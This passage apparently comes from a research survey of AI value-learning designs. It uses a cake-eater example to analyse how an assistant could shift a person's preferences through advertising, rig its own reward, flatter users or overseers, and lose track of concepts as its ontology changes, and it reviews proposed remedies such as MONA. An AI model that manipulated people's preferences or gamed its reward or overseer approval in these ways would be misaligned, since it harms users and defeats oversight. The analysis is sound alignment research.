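One reply is that learners already infer the views of people who aren't there to ask. To predict the next sentence of a philosopher's book, a language model has to work out the philosopher's opinions from whatever internal description it uses, and its training constantly requires this. Designers can also test an assistant by having it predict a person's answer before the person gives it. Performance on these tasks is fair evidence of how a learner will handle decisions that somebody could check, but weaker evidence for decisions that nobody will ever review, because no test can include them.

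### How the three designs fare

Assistance games, preference synthesis and concept search are exposed to these failures in different places.

| Design | Can the machine gain by moving its estimate? | Can it mistake something else for the person? | What if its concepts change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Yes, if it plans with a better predictor than the formula it learns from | Easily, because the rules treat whatever produces the actions as the person | The reward parameters need translating, because they refer to the old states |
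| Preference synthesis | Less, if it uses only answers from before it could influence the person | Less easily, because it starts from one brain | Words such as "healthy" lose the outside facts that gave them meaning |
| Concept search | It depends on whether the goal is the present want or any future one | Yes, because the learner draws the boundary itself | The old pointer may pick out something else, so developers must search again |

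An assistance game is consistent as long as the machine uses one human policy π for both learning and prediction. But the machine then predicts people badly, so its designers will be tempted to use a better model for prediction. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant already had separate outputs for the blueprint and the person's next action. The two outputs stayed consistent in training because both learned from the same simulated person, whose blueprint nothing in the game could alter.

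Armstrong's preference synthesis uses short, mostly hypothetical questions, which leaves the machine less room to steer the answers. But an advertisement seen beforehand can still influence them. Someone who has just seen a glossy picture of a cake may imagine a nicer cake when comparing the two plates, and the machine will record a heavier weight for the preference for cake.

Concept search starts closest to having a single description of the human, since developers look for the want inside the same network that makes the predictions. But if mechanistic re-description has gone far enough, the network may not contain the want. Developers could notice this failure because no candidate would pass their tests. The failure is harder to notice with the cake formula, which always produces a value for Δ, however little of the behaviour comes from wanting. Concept search loses this advantage if developers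 rely on a probe, which also returns a result whether or not the concept exists.

### Keeping the two descriptions together

The most direct repair is to use one model for both jobs. As with the habit term, the designers could add a term a to βΔ in the cake formula, but apply it only when the advertisement is showing. A rate of 95% then gives a ≈ 1.9, and Δ stays at 1, so the assistant no longer expects the campaign to raise its estimate. But the designers have then decided that advertisements push people without revealing or changing what they want. A model that put the whole effect into Δ would be equally consistent, so consistency prevents a foreseeable drift in the estimate but doesn't show that the model is right about what people want.

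A shared model is also harder to inspect. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner doubts that designers could extract values as a separate object, partly because parts trained together become intertwined. What the machine learns about how people want it to reason might even change how it makes decisions.

In *AI and World Models*, Robert Worden (2026) wants to keep the shared model explicit. He argues that a world model meant to veto harmful AI actions must cover people's social and mental lives as well as physics. It should include a common ground with the user, meaning the facts both sides take for granted, including what the other knows and wants. If the cake-eater says "not that one tonight", the common ground determines which cake they mean, and both sides then add the refusal to it. Worden has built a working model of conversation in which the speaker's and listener's versions of the common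 ground stay in step after each utterance. He used ordinary software rather than a neural network so that people can prove things about the model.

Following a conversation is a much smaller task than predicting a household, and Worden calls a model of the social world a daunting research challenge. Theories of human behaviour give only broad ranges of outcomes, so an explicit model built on them would probably predict worse than a neural network running beside it. The system would then have two conflicting descriptions again. Worden suggests that broad uncertainty should make the veto more cautious, which would help but would also block useful actions.

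Another remedy is to train the agent-level model on how people describe people. Steiner argues that designers can't tune that model for prediction alone, because this would turn it into the predictor. Limiting its computing power doesn't pick out a single model either, since the psychological theories people use have changed over history. The model therefore needs information from humans about humans. For the cake-eater, this could supply the distinction between a and Δ that the formula lacks, as when a friend says "you only buy that because of the advert".

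However, people's descriptions of each other can be poor. Worden notes that what we think others think of us is often wrong, and the language models that Liu, Geng and colleagues tested predicted that people would be far more rational than they are. Influence can also change people's descriptions. After a year of advertisements, the cake-eater may sincerely say that they have always loved cake.

Designers can instead model influence explicitly, as Carroll and colleagues do in their framework for changing reward functions. By their definition, a machine influences someone if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the machine had done nothing. The campaign counts as influence if it changes what the cake-eater wants, but so does a cookery lesson that teaches them to enjoy vegetables.

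*Constructive Alignment* tries to separate the two by dividing preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Changes to these preferences should be coherent, rest on sound beliefs and have the person's endorsement on reflection. There should also be a limit on how much the machine influences the person, relative to a baseline policy. If an advertisement strengthened a craving but left the person's goal of eating better unchanged, the result would appear as a conflict between layers. This is more informative than a single Δ, but somebody has to measure the layers, and the paper reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences.

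Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to remove the incentive without judging which influence is good. They compare several instructions for an agent whose reward is written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own, but one told to maximise the reward that *would have been* there if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by doing so. The kitchen assistant could likewise use the estimate it would have reached if it had never advertised. The predictor gives 73% for that case, so the estimate stays at 1.

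This protects the person only from the assistant's own influence. If a supermarket would have run the same campaign anyway, the estimate would still be 2.9. The method also needs a precise definition of "what the person would have chosen", which brings back the problem of connecting words to the learner's concepts. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers must therefore either get a great deal right in advance, or keep the ability to correct the process and accept some risk that the machine will exploit it.

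Recent theory doesn't always include the assistant's influence on a person's preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets those preferences change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so its assistant can face a cake-eater whose tastes vary but can't cause the variation. The paper mentions a harder adaptive setting, in which preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

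A good model of how people are influenced can also be used to influence them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning each person's preferences, but warns that a system that knows someone's biases and emotional weak points could write exactly the message that would sway them. It also describes a kind of preference laundering, in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's. With the advertising term a in the formula, the assistant no longer misreads the campaign, but it also learns how well the campaign works.

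The usual proposal for ontological crises is to find the concept again after each update. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation only for natural latents, and real choices are rarely as tidy as the two shopping lists, so developers will mostly have to rely on approximate versions of the theorem.

The redundancy condition still suggests a test. Developers could check whether the concept they have found agrees with the person's restaurant orders and birthday requests as well as their choices at home. If the campaign changes only the choices at home and the new concept jumps to 2.9, the concept is probably tracking the advertisement. The test fails if the campaign also changes the orders and requests. When several translations pass, developers could prefer the one that gives the simplest goal or the one that values similar situations similarly, but either preference adds another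 normative assumption.

Finally, designers can limit how hard or how far ahead a machine optimises. Carroll and colleagues found that a shorter horizon puts slow kinds of influence out of reach and leaves less time for other kinds to increase reward, but it can also hide long-term damage. They also studied systems that score each moment by the person's reward function at that moment. They proved that, in a simple class of cases, such a system will permanently change the person if its horizon is long enough and the change allows a higher average reward than any policy could achieve without it. With clickbait, however, a longer horizon can help. A system that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one that looks further may account for users' loss of trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

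In *MONA* (2025), the agent optimises only its current step, but part of its reward is approval from an overseer who considers the long-term consequences. The paper proves that such an agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control everything that follows. The cake campaign would no longer appeal to the MONA agent, because it increases reward only in later months.

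The learner still has an incentive to control current approval, which is easy to win in the wrong way. *Position* (2026) argues that labels from single chat sessions reward agreeing with users and validating their framing, even when this works against their longer-term interests. A separate overseer may be harder to flatter than the user, but still has to judge whether the cake-eater would be better off. The protection is therefore only as good as the overseer's model of that person, and an overseer who doesn't know that the advertisement works may approve it.
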